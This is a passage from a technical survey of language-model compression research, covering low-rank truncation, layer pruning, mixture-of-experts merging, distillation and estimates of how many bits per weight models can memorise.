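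Truncating a matrix works better when it minimises the error in the matrix's output rather than in the matrix itself. *SVD-LLM V2* (2025) writes this error as ‖WX − W′X‖, where X contains sample inputs and W′ is the truncated matrix. The error depends on how often inputs point along a direction as well as on its singular value, so a direction with a large singular value may be dispensable if inputs rarely point along it. Wanda makes the same improvement for single weights.

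*Dobi-SVD* (2025) truncates the activations instead of the weights. In five layers of Llama-2-7B, this harmed the model less than truncating the weights to the same number of directions. Mathematics partly guarantees this result, since truncating a batch of activations directly gives the smallest possible error for that batch. The best directions can also differ between texts, so the activations on any one text may need few directions even if the matrix needs nearly all of its directions to handle every text.

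### Comparison with random matrices

Comparing a matrix's spectrum, its list of singular values, with that of a random matrix can help show how much of the spectrum reflects learning. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, September 2026) contains the numbers needed for this comparison, although its aim was to test whether methods that physicists use to describe large collections of particles could also compress language models. Lu committed the predictions and pass marks to a public repository before collecting the data, and an AI research agent ran the experiments.

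One method was the tensor network, which replaces a large table of numbers with a chain of small ones. It works well when most of the dependence is between neighbours, as in a row of atoms. To test whether this holds for weights, Lu split each weight's row number and column number into two parts, like the tens and units of a two-digit number. Lu then rearranged the weights into a new matrix, using the first parts to set each weight's row and the second parts to set its column. If the weights suited the chain format, the new matrix should have needed fewer directions than the original.

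It needed more. The table shows how many singular values are needed to capture 98% of the sum of squares in one MLP matrix from each of two models. The last column shows the number predicted by the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard formula for the singular values of a large random matrix, for a matrix of the same shape filled with independent random numbers.

| Model | Matrix | Original order | After regrouping | Random numbers |
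|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 × 14,336 | 3,713 | 3,804 | 3,804 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 × 12,288 | 3,668 | 3,764 | 3,764 |

In their original order, the weights need only about 2.5% fewer directions than random numbers. After regrouping, they need the same number, so the regrouping destroyed the little structure this measure had detected. Capturing 98% of the Mistral matrix would take so many directions that the "compressed" version would be about 17% larger than the original.

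But this count is a crude measure. A few exceptionally large singular values can carry much of what was learnt in training and still hardly affect the count. The result shows that most of the directions are too evenly spread to discard without much loss, but it doesn't show that the matrix is random.

Lu's other tests of the idea also failed. One replaced each token's vector in GPT-2's embedding matrix with its own small tensor network. Lu had predicted that the matrix would shrink at least eightfold while perplexity rose by at most 1%. The best version was 1.55 times as large as the original, because 94% of the vectors needed the largest network allowed, which holds 1,193 numbers in place of 768. Lu's explanation is that the entries of such a vector have no natural order, so adjacent entries have no special relationship that a chain could exploit.

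Another test was a search for a coordinate system in which the attention weights of Pythia-160M would be sparse. The prediction was that 55 to 75% of them could be removed with at most a 2% increase in perplexity, but the actual figure was 5.4%, no better than in a random coordinate system or the original one. The model is tiny, and Lu suspects that the way it encodes word positions is incompatible with this kind of rotation. The result is still evidence against the idea that a simple change of coordinates will show most attention weights to be superfluous.

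Some matrices are low-rank despite the negative results. When Lu took the inputs into account and allowed a 2% error, the query and key matrices fell below the break-even point in all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, but the MLP's down-projection matrix did so in only eight layers. The evidence for the tensor-network result in 7- and 8-billion-weight models comes from a single matrix in each model.

*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with similar results, compared tensor formats with ordinary matrix methods on models with 6 to 30 billion weights. At equal compression, the tensor formats never did better. Compressing only the attention matrices hardly changed perplexity, but it hardly reduced the file size either. Compressing the MLPs saved more space but damaged the model badly. The small effect of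 compressing attention on perplexity may explain why studies such as *LESTD* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which applies a tensor method to attention, report more encouraging results.

Zagitov and colleagues also show that preserving a tiny part of a matrix can require nearly all its directions. Some models contain a "super-weight", a single weight whose removal can raise perplexity by several orders of magnitude. Llama-2-7B has one in an early MLP matrix. It contributes almost nothing to the matrix's total sum of squares, so truncated SVD may not preserve it. Zagitov and colleagues needed at least 1,500 directions to restore this weight, and storing that many takes half as much space as the full 4,096 × 11,008 matrix. Restoring the other critical weights they identified took nearly all 4,096 directions, well past the point where truncation stops saving space.

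The same sensitivity appeared in a matrix that had no super-weight. Some newer methods therefore store a few important weights separately and use a low-rank approximation only for the rest. This works better for compression, and it implies that an analyst who studies only a matrix's largest singular values may miss some of the weights the model depends on most.

Low-rank truncation also interferes with rounding. *Break Through the Compression Bottleneck* (2026) proves mathematically that the two interact, and reports that combining them substantially worsens performance unless engineers correct for the interaction.

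### Layers

Removing a whole layer sounds more drastic than removing directions, but transformers are surprisingly tolerant of it. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives:

x_(l+1) = x_l + f(x_l)

If a layer's update f(x_l) is small compared with its input x_l, skipping the layer gives the next one nearly the same vector. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* that this is the main reason models survive the loss of middle layers. The first and last layers are exceptions, and removing the last layer can make performance collapse.

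Two studies established the approach of removing whole layers. ShortGPT ranks layers by importance and removes the least important. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, by Gromov and colleagues, removes layers whose output vectors point in almost the same direction as their input vectors. Ma and colleagues report that Llama-2-70B still scored well on the knowledge test MMLU after Gromov's team removed 40% of its layers.

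He and colleagues tested whether this tolerance extends to writing. They removed either the attention or the MLP from eight of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B-Instruct without retraining it.

| Test | What the model must do | Full model | Without 8 attention parts | Without 8 MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | – | 7.1 billion | 6.8 billion | 5.7 billion |
| MMLU | Choose one of four answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
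| BoolQ | Answer yes or no | 85.9 | 86.0 | 78.2 |
| NQ-Open | Write a short factual answer | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| NarrativeQA | Write an answer about a story | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | Write out a solution | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP | Write a short program | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Without the eight MLPs, the model kept 95% of its MMLU score but solved no GSM8K problems. The same removal did less damage to a related model that turns documents into vectors for search, whose average score fell only from 58.9 to 56.8. Qwen-2.5-7B failed similarly to the first model. When asked to add 48 and half of 48, it answered correctly after losing four attention parts or four MLPs, but produced gibberish after losing eight of either.

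He and colleagues explain this by tracing the effect of pruning through the model. The internal vectors change little in direction, and the logits change even less, but converting logits into probabilities amplifies the changes. Suppose the right token has a probability of 90%, and pruning lowers its logit by 2 and leaves the others unchanged. Its probability falls to 55%. It is still the most likely token, so a test that takes the top choice shows no loss, but a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities will choose a wrong one almost half the time. Each wrong token becomes part of the text that the model continues.

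Similarity in direction is also insensitive to small changes. He and colleagues derive an approximation in which similarity falls by half the square of the sideways change, measured relative to the vector's length. A sideways change a fifth as long as the vector therefore leaves the similarity at about 0.98. Engineers who rank layers this way can easily underestimate how much a layer does.

The results for factual knowledge depend on the test. After losing eight MLPs, Mistral could still recognise facts on MMLU but could no longer state them on NQ-Open. *UniComp* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared pruning, quantisation and distillation on more than 40 datasets and found that compression largely preserves factual recall but weakens multi-step reasoning, instruction following and the use of other languages. The Mistral result suggests this finding needs qualifying, because a compressed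 model may still be able to pick a fact out of a list when it can no longer state it.

An analyst can use the multiple-choice results to narrow down where the model selects among given answers. For example, the eight attention parts contributed almost nothing to the choice on MMLU. But an account of the whole model should still include them, because the model needed them to write programs. Retraining can restore some of what pruning removes, but the analyst would then be studying changed weights.

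### Experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so 94% are idle on any one token. Being idle on one token doesn't make an expert redundant. If the router used all the experts equally, each would handle one token in 16, and even an expert that handles very few might be the only one trained for a particular language.

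However, Zagitov and colleagues point out a reason to expect overlap. Developers train the router to spread tokens evenly, which can push similar work onto several experts. They compared two ways of exploiting this. MoBE writes an expert's matrix as the product of two smaller ones, one belonging to that expert alone and the other a mixture of building blocks that all the experts in the layer share. TD-MoE stacks all the experts into a three-dimensional block of numbers and compresses the block as a whole. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoBE stayed close to the original at every level of compression they tried, while TD-MoE did much worse.

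An experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, helps to explain the difference. Zagitov and colleagues compressed it to the same size in two ways. In the first version, they kept all the experts distinct and compressed the matrices inside them. In the second, they described all the experts as mixtures of a smaller number of underlying experts, which left more room for detail inside each. The second version scored lower on every benchmark.

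Experts can therefore share components without being interchangeable. This experiment merged experts rather than deleting them, so a user who needs only one of a model's abilities might still be able to delete the experts that serve the others. The shared components may be more useful to an analyst than spare experts, because explaining one component would explain part of every expert that uses it. But nobody has shown in these experiments that the components have recognisable roles.

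### Gradual or abrupt failure

Compression seems to do little harm for a while and then a great deal. Ma's team pursued this in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Model Compression* (2026), which argues that models collapse once compression passes a critical point. As Gupta reports the findings, the collapse comes after removing

- 55–65% of individual weights
- 30–45% of the model in whole parts
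- 16–40% through low-rank truncation, depending on the method.

For quantisation the limit is about 3 bits, which fits the steep losses below that level.

These ranges give rough limits for current methods, but they depend on what counts as collapse. Removing whole MLPs that held 20% of Mistral's weights, well below the range for whole parts, cut its GSM8K score to zero but barely lowered its MMLU score.

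The drop is abrupt partly because errors accumulate over long tasks. Suppose a solution takes 200 tokens and one serious mistake ruins it. A model that makes such a mistake on 1% of tokens gets 13% of its solutions right, while a model that does so on 3% gets only 0.2% right. Real models sometimes correct themselves, so this is only an illustration.

In a random matrix, deleting the smallest 50%, 60% and 70% of the entries changes the output by about 27%, 36% and 47%, a steady increase with no threshold. So if a real model collapses when between 55% and 65% of its weights are deleted, the cause must be how later layers respond to the growing error, or a few components that fail suddenly.

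Gupta favours the second explanation. He proposes that collapse happens when pruning uses up the spare capacity of components that perform important functions, and that an interpretability method could identify these components before pruning. To test this, he trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the 384 attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. He then gave each head a "capability density" score based on how many features it used, how evenly it used them and how consistent they were across topics.

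A head's density did not predict how much perplexity rose when Gupta ablated it. He then deleted half the weights in the heads' output matrices. Perplexity rose from 26.68 to 27.57 when he treated all heads alike, to 27.87 when he protected the high-density heads, and to 27.86 when he protected the low-density heads. Using the information from the autoencoders therefore gave slightly worse results than ignoring it, and it made almost no difference which heads he protected.

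Gupta blames the small model, the use of perplexity and the brief training of the autoencoders, which saw only about 65,000 tokens. Those are real weaknesses, and an experiment without them might succeed, but this one does not support the idea that an analyst's features show which weights can be removed.

### Why wide networks can be pruned

El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025) try to explain why pruning works. In *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, they prove that sufficiently wide networks contain sparse versions that behave almost identically to the full network. Their theorem covers plain stacks of MLP layers, without attention.

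The proof uses a randomised method. To keep a fraction p of the weights, it replaces a weight w with w/p with probability p, and with zero otherwise. With p = 0.5, half the weights disappear on average and the other half double. The average value of each weight stays the same:

p × (w/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = w

The first-order effects on the error therefore cancel out on average, leaving only the smaller second-order effects. At each step the method changes the weight that matters least by this measure. El Cheairi and colleagues show that the average error over the random choices is small. At least one of the resulting networks must do as well as the average, so a good sparse network exists.

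The theorem requires limits on how much a layer can stretch a vector and on the size of any single weight. The activation function must not amplify differences, and the inputs must have bounded length. The layers to be pruned must have far more inputs than outputs, or belong to a pair that first expands the vector and then shrinks it greatly. The proof adds a step that caps the length of the vectors leaving each pruned layer. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that for any desired sparsity and accuracy, a sufficiently wide network can be pruned to achieve both.

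"Sufficiently wide" is far from what language models provide. El Cheairi and colleagues measured the two limits in TinyBERT, a small language model, and obtained 5.5 for stretching and 28.4 for weight size. For a layer that must lose half its weights, their condition then becomes

outputs / inputs ≤ 0.00038 × δ

where δ is a positive constant that depends on the error allowed. Even with δ = 1, the layer would need about 2,600 times as many inputs as outputs. In a typical transformer MLP the ratio is about four. The theorem also establishes only that a good sparse network exists, and leaves aside how quickly anyone could find it. It therefore can't predict how many weights a particular released model can lose, although the authors' experiments on small networks confirm that pruning does less harm as width increases.

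The theorem is more informative about where this kind of redundancy comes from. It assumes no patterns in the data or weights, and its limits on the weights also hold for typical randomly initialised networks. So even an untrained network can be wide enough that most of its weights can be removed.

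## What does training a smaller copy show about redundancy?

NVIDIA removed almost half the weights of a 15.6-billion-weight model, then recovered most of its test scores by training what remained to imitate the original. This training, called distillation, can show that a smaller network is enough for the tested behaviour, but not which of the original's weights were unnecessary, because the smaller network ends up with different weights and may reach the same answers in another way.

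### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, a model adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a text. In distillation, a small model (the student) adjusts its weights to match the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. The usual measure of the mismatch is the KL divergence:

loss = Σ p_i × log(p_i / q_i)

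Here p_i is the teacher's probability for token i and q_i is the student's. The loss is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability.

Suppose a training text reads "The vet examined the dog", and the models have to predict the last word from three candidates.

| Next token | Single label | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
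| cat | 0% | 35% | 30% | 10% |
| piano | 0% | 5% | 10% | 30% |

The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of "dog", so it is 0.74 bits for both students. The distillation loss is 0.03 bits for student A and 0.50 bits for student B, which gives "piano" a higher probability than "cat". Training on the single label also pushes both students to lower the probability of "cat". A student would need many similar sentences, some of them ending in "cat", to learn the right balance, whereas the teacher's probabilities provide it in one sentence.

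*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the method. It argued that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers reveal how the model generalises. For example, a model may be very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Because such probabilities are often tiny, Hinton and his colleagues divided the logits by a number called the temperature before converting the logits into probabilities. A temperature of 2 would change the teacher's probabilities in the table to 49%, 37% and 14%, so "piano" would count for more.

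"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of recognising handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it also learnt from the large network's probabilities, a method called distillation. In another run, the smaller network's training examples included no 3s. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after an adjustment to the single number that set how readily it answered "3". It had learnt what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. Distillation can therefore transfer behaviour on kinds of input that the smaller network has never seen. The transfer was less complete when the training examples included only 7s and 8s, as the smaller network then got 13.2% of the test wrong even after a similar adjustment.

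### Pruning followed by distillation

Most recent students don't start from random weights. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, started from NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 15B and cut the parts with the weakest activations. They kept all 32 layers but reduced the vectors from 6,144 to 4,096 entries and the MLPs from 24,576 to 16,384 neurons. They trained this pruned model by distillation to get Minitron 8B, then pruned and distilled again to get Minitron 4B. The last column of the table shows an older NVIDIA model trained from scratch.

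| | Nemotron-4 15B (teacher) | Minitron 8B | Minitron 4B | Nemotron-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15.6 billion | 8.3 billion | 4.2 billion | 8.5 billion |
| Training tokens | 8 trillion | 94 billion | 94 billion | 3.8 trillion |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.6 | 63.8 | 58.6 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 84.6 | 80.7 | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 48.5 | 51.3 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
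| HumanEval (programming) | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.3 | 20.7 |

Minitron 8B kept 96% of its teacher's MMLU score after retraining on about 1% as many tokens as the teacher was trained on. It also beat the older model on all four tests, though differences in training data may explain part of the gap. Minitron 4B kept 88% of the teacher's MMLU score but only half of its GSM8K score.

The pruned network worked very poorly before retraining. In a shorter experiment at the 8B size, the pruned network's KL divergence from the teacher was 6.33 immediately after pruning and 0.37 after 1.8 billion tokens of distillation. A network of the same size with random weights went from 12.27 to 2.34. The surviving weights were a much better starting point than random ones, but they didn't contain a working copy of the model.

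Retraining also changed which cuts looked best. Removing only neurons and attention heads did less damage at first than also shortening the vectors (5.07 against 6.33), but slightly more after retraining (0.42 against 0.37). A ranking of parts by the damage their removal causes can therefore differ before and after retraining.

Muralidharan and colleagues trained several 4B models with the same amount of computation to find out what the teacher's probabilities contributed. With ordinary training, a randomly initialised model and a pruned model both scored about 24% on MMLU, roughly the score expected from guessing. A pruned model trained with distillation scored 37.8%, and pruning in two steps raised this to 42.5%. The comparison didn't include a randomly initialised model distilled with the same amount of computation, so it can't show how much of the final score depended on inheriting the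 teacher's weights.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, compared the two methods using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and up to 512 billion training tokens. Without a teacher, a model's loss follows the formula

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens, E is the unpredictability of the text itself, and the other letters are positive constants. As D grows, the term with B shrinks towards zero but the term with A stays the same. Each size of model therefore has a minimum loss that more data can't reduce.

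Distillation helps a student approach this minimum with less data, but doesn't lower it. The benefit lasts up to a threshold that rises with the student's size, beyond which ordinary training does as well or better. If an engineer also has to train the teacher, distillation saves computation only when the teacher has other uses, such as teaching several students.

These results limit what we can infer about a teacher from a successful student. If a 4-billion-weight model could reach the same loss without a teacher, given enough data, then the student's success shows what a model of that size can do. A good small model trained from scratch would be the same kind of evidence that the larger model has more weights than its behaviour requires.

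A student's poor performance is even weaker evidence that the teacher needed all its weights. Busbridge and colleagues found a "capacity gap", in which the student eventually gets worse as the teacher improves, because the teacher's probabilities become harder to match. In some runs the student ended up with a lower loss than its teacher, so it wasn't simply a compressed copy. The study measured loss on English web text, and the thresholds for particular abilities may differ.

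### Reasoning, rare facts and unusual inputs

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes how NVIDIA shrank a reasoning model from 12 billion weights to 8.9 billion. The model writes out long working before it answers, and it uses Mamba layers, which carry information along the text in a running summary, in place of most attention layers. Scores depended heavily on how many layers were kept. After 6 billion tokens of distillation, versions with 56, 54 and 52 of the original 62 layers averaged 51.5%, 47.4% and 44.9% on reasoning tests.

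NVIDIA kept 56 layers and compared ways to narrow them. Two candidates had almost the same number of weights, but the one that kept all its Mamba heads and had narrower MLPs scored 63.0%, against 59.1% for the other. NVIDIA distilled the chosen model on about 136 billion tokens in total, including texts of up to 262,144 tokens to restore its ability to handle long documents. According to NVIDIA, the model performed about as well as its teacher on most benchmarks.

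NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning and training on human preferences, so not all of that performance came from the teacher. These stages were critical for following instructions and using software tools. One of them temporarily lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score, and another round of distillation restored it. The final model is evidence that 8.9 billion weights can support this level of reasoning, but its scores don't measure how much of that ability came from the teacher.

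Obscure facts may transfer less well. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and a 4B Minitron student on 200 questions from SimpleQA, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. The average margin, meaning the difference in logits between the right answer and a chosen wrong one, fell from 3.24 in the teacher to 2.53 in the student, so the right answer typically went from about 26 times as likely as the wrong one to about 13 times. On simple number sequences, the student's margin was slightly larger than the teacher's. The fall on SimpleQA is uncertain (95% interval 0.13 to 1.30), and a smaller margin doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers.

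Haskins and Adams cite a 2020 study by Hendrycks and colleagues in which distilled models often matched their teachers on familiar kinds of text but did worse on unfamiliar or corrupted text. The study predates current reasoning models, so it is only a reason to test those newer models on such inputs.

### Surplus in a function and surplus in its weights

A program can have no surplus steps even when a shorter program computes the same result. For example, one program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. The second is much shorter and gives the same answer, but deleting any addition from the first would make its answer wrong.

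If an engineer can delete some of a model's weights without changing its behaviour, the remaining weights are a smaller network that does the same job. But training a smaller student model to match a teacher's behaviour doesn't show that an engineer could delete any of the teacher's weights, because the student's weights may have nothing in common with any part of the teacher.

Pruning with distillation doesn't solve this problem, even though the student starts with some of the teacher's weights, because the same teacher can be pruned in quite different ways. Muralidharan and colleagues made one version of Nemotron-4 by deleting 16 of its 32 layers and another by thinning all 32. After the same short retraining, their losses were 2.155 and 2.049 respectively. The layers missing from the first version are all present, though thinner, in the second. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*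 (2024) describes a similar pair of 4B students made from Llama 3.1 8B. Such a pair suggests that a model about half the size is enough for much of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that any particular layer was surplus.

### Comparing circuits

Haskins and Adams studied GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and its student DistilGPT2, which has six. They gave both models sequences such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", padded with irrelevant words, and ablated one component at a time to see which ones the models needed to continue the count.

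The student kept heads that detect the numbers, move them to the end of the text and work out the next one. It also seemed to have merged the work of two of the teacher's MLPs into one. But it relied on the remaining heads much more heavily:

| Role of the ablated head | Change in the teacher's margin | Change in the student's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves numbers to the final position | −42% | −73% |
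| Works out the next number | −35% | −78% |

The larger Llama pair showed the same tendency more weakly. On the same task, the student had eight components that each reduced the margin by at least 20% when ablated, while the teacher had two. Some of the teacher's surplus therefore seems to be back-up parts that the student lacks.

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) studied two other tasks in the same GPT-2 pair. In one, the models completed a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which any later year is plausible. The teacher gave a later year 94.0% of the time and the student 87.3%. A head in the teacher's layer 9 that attends to the starting year had a close match in the student's layer 4, with a correlation of 0.945 between their attention patterns.

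In the other task, the one with Mary and John, the model has to name the person who received the drink. Accuracy fell from 94.8% in the teacher to 35.2% in the student, below the 50% expected from guessing, and no head in the student retrieved the name as the teacher's heads did. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that this circuit needs more layers than the student has. But the year circuit also uses the teacher's late layers, and the student retained it. DistilBERT, another six-layer student, still favoured the right name in Haskins and Adams' tests, although it has the advantage of reading the text on both sides of the missing word. Six layers may therefore be enough for the task, even if this student didn't learn it.

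Faumi and Sumanathilaka say the year head was remapped to an earlier layer. A simpler explanation is that DistilGPT2 inherited the head, because its developers initialised it with every other layer of GPT-2. The head is number 1 in its layer in both models. In Haskins and Adams' GPT-2 results, the four closest matches all kept their head numbers, while three looser matches did not. With 12 heads per layer, four matches would all keep their numbers by chance about once in 20,000 times. The strong similarities between these two models are probably weak evidence of what a student with random initial weights would learn.

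Overall similarity scores can also mislead. Haskins and Adams devised a score that compares the activations of matched components and how much each matters to the task. It gave the GPT-2 pair 0.92 on the Mary and John task, even though the student on average preferred the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka instead compared features, by applying sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 to both models. In the middle and late layers, the activity of the same features correlated at only about 0.53. This method can't detect features that exist only in the student.

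### From the student back to the teacher

An analyst who finds a circuit in a student could use it to decide where to look in the teacher. They would first need to find the corresponding parts of the teacher, then ablate or alter those parts and check that the teacher's output changes as predicted. They would also need to test inputs on which the two models disagree, and look for parts of the teacher with no counterpart in the student.

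Findings about the head that works out the next number carry over partly from the student to the teacher. In the student, the correct next number was among the head's five most favoured tokens in 97% of examples, and the previous number was among them in 4%. In the teacher, the figures were 87% and 59%. Someone who had studied only the student would have predicted the teacher head's main role correctly but missed its tendency to repeat the previous number. They would also have expected ablating the head to do more than twice as much harm as it did.

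*Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains a student to match selected circuits in its teacher as well as the teacher's outputs, and reports that the student then solves tasks with similar mechanisms. This could make a student a more reliable guide to its teacher, but someone has to locate the teacher's circuits first.

The smaller versions in a nested model correspond more directly to the largest one because they share its weights, so an analyst could list exactly which weights each version leaves out. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) extends this approach to reasoning models, partly to avoid a separate distillation for each size. But nested models are deliberately trained so that the smaller versions work. Finding that a nested model contains a small set of weights that works on its own is therefore no evidence that an ordinary released model does.

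## How much information do the weights hold?

Two experiments on random data suggest that a small language model can memorise about 2 to 4 bits per weight. A file that stores each weight in 16 bits is therefore about 4 to 8 times larger than the amount of data such a model can memorise. We don't know how much of its capacity a released model uses. A mathematical theory relates the number of bits a model needs to the number of weight settings that work about equally well, but current methods can't reliably calculate how many bits a large model needs.

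### Memorising biographies and random tokens

Measuring how much information a model stores requires data that contain a known amount of it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) uses invented people with random names, birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors, employers and pronouns. The attributes other than the name have about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so they contain 47.6 bits per person. Picking a million names from 160 million possible names adds about 7.3 bits per person. A million biographies therefore contain about 55 million bits.

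Allen-Zhu and Li wrote the biographies out in English and trained GPT-2-style models on them, with 1 million to 500 million weights. They then measured how well each model predicted the names and attributes. A model that gives the right university a probability of 1/4, for example, still lacks 2 bits about it. Subtracting the missing bits from the total gives the number of bits per weight:

R = N × (log₂ N₀ − name loss + 47.6 − attribute loss) / P

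Here N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names, and P is the number of weights. Both losses are in bits per person. Even a perfect model has a name loss of log₂ N, because it can't predict which person comes next.

When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per weight and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 presentations, they stored about 1 bit per weight. Architecture made little difference at 1,000 presentations. Models without any MLPs stored about as much, and a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer stored only 1.3 times less per weight. The models could also use most of what they had stored. After further training on questions about half of the people described in the facts, they could answer questions about the other half.

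In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on meaningless sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, someone with the model can encode the sequence in 64 bits, so the model has memorised the other 640.

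Morris and colleagues trained models with about 100,000 to 20 million weights on increasingly large sets of sequences. The amount memorised rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per weight for models trained in BF16. Individual models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94, and the overall estimate is 3.6. With 32-bit weights the average was 3.83, so doubling the precision increased it by only 9%. They describe their figures as lower bounds, since training may not find the best possible weights.

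Repetition may explain part of the gap between the two results. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences in each step. Their model with 6.86 million weights could be filled by about 36,000 sequences, and a run of that length would repeat a set that size about 57,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual knowledge to estimate the size of models whose weights are secret, treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

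### Capacity and file size

The table applies both estimates to a model with 8 billion weights. This is a long extrapolation, because the model is 16 times the size of the largest in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments and 400 times the size of the largest in Morris and colleagues' random-token tests.

| Bits stored per weight | File size | Capacity at 2 bits per weight | Capacity at 3.6 bits per weight |
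|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 gigabits | 16 gigabits (12.5%) | 29 gigabits (23%) |
| 8 | 64 gigabits | 16 gigabits (25%) | 29 gigabits (45%) |
| 4 | 32 gigabits | 16 gigabits (50%) | 29 gigabits (90%) |

At 16 bits per weight, more than three quarters of the file is surplus on either estimate, even if the model has memorised as much as it can. At 4 bits per weight, only 3 gigabits are surplus on the higher estimate.

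The last row assumes that rounding leaves the capacity unchanged. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with software based on GPTQ. Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect, even on models that were already full, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. For the 8-billion-weight model, that would be 5.6 gigabits in a 32-gigabit file. The facts would have fitted into 4 bits per weight, but rounding a finished model didn't preserve them. They suggest that a good 4-bit model may need quantisation during training.

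Released models often score nearly as well on tests when their weights are rounded to 4 bits, which seems to conflict with this loss. They may store fewer arbitrary facts for their size than the models in the experiment, or the tests may not cover the facts they lose. Rounding methods have also improved since 2024.

### How full is a released model?

A model's capacity is the most it can store under favourable conditions. A model with 100 million weights could hold about 200 million bits of biographical information, but if an engineer trains it on biographies of only a million people, it can't learn more than the 55 million bits in the data. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with spare capacity learnt nearly everything in the data, so this model would be about a quarter full. An analyst couldn't tell that from its file size or number of weights.

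Junk in the training data can also leave a model with much less useful knowledge than it has room for. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took seven eighths of the training tokens from junk biographies of 100 million people, so many that the model saw few of them more than once. After 100 presentations of each useful fact, the model had stored one twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. A web page's address could serve the same purpose in real training data.

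On the other hand, developers train released models on far more text than the models could memorise. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so at 3.6 bits per weight it could retain about one bit for every 500 tokens. Such models therefore probably use much of their capacity. Kumar and colleagues found that longer training makes models more sensitive to rounding, which also suggests this, but sensitivity to rounding doesn't measure how many bits the weights hold.

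The method of Morris and colleagues can't give the count either. On real text, it measures what a model has memorised about particular passages beyond what a reference model can predict from general patterns, so it doesn't count the bits that those patterns occupy. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) measures the information that whole language models retain about their input, but in the activations, not the weights.

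### Facts and procedures

A model's behaviour depends on facts that have to be stored one by one and on procedures that may have a much shorter description. If birthdays are random, no rule can predict one from the others, so any compressed model that can still reproduce a person's birthday must use bits to store it. Arbitrary facts therefore set a minimum size for a model that retains them.

The city where each person works is an exception in the biographies, because the employer always determines it. If the 263 employers were all in different cities, listing each employer's city would take about 8 bits per employer, or 2,100 bits in total. Storing randomly chosen working cities for a million people would take about 8 million bits.

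Arithmetic offers a larger saving. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers between 0 and 999, so a table of their sums, at 11 bits each, takes 11 million bits. The school method of adding digits and carrying needs only 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. At 5 bits each, these take 1,000 bits, plus a short instruction to work from right to left. The method also works for longer numbers.

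Training may not find the short method, and a transformer may need many more than 1,000 bits of weights to carry it out. But some evidence suggests that models move from memorising towards general patterns when they run out of capacity. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on web text, models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. With more data, they memorised less about each passage and became better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to share information between examples.

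Another test checked whether models could continue a passage exactly from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small datasets could continue every training passage. Models trained on large datasets continued training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so they succeeded because the text was predictable, not because they had memorized it. This result applies to data without duplicates, whereas real training data can repeat a passage many times.

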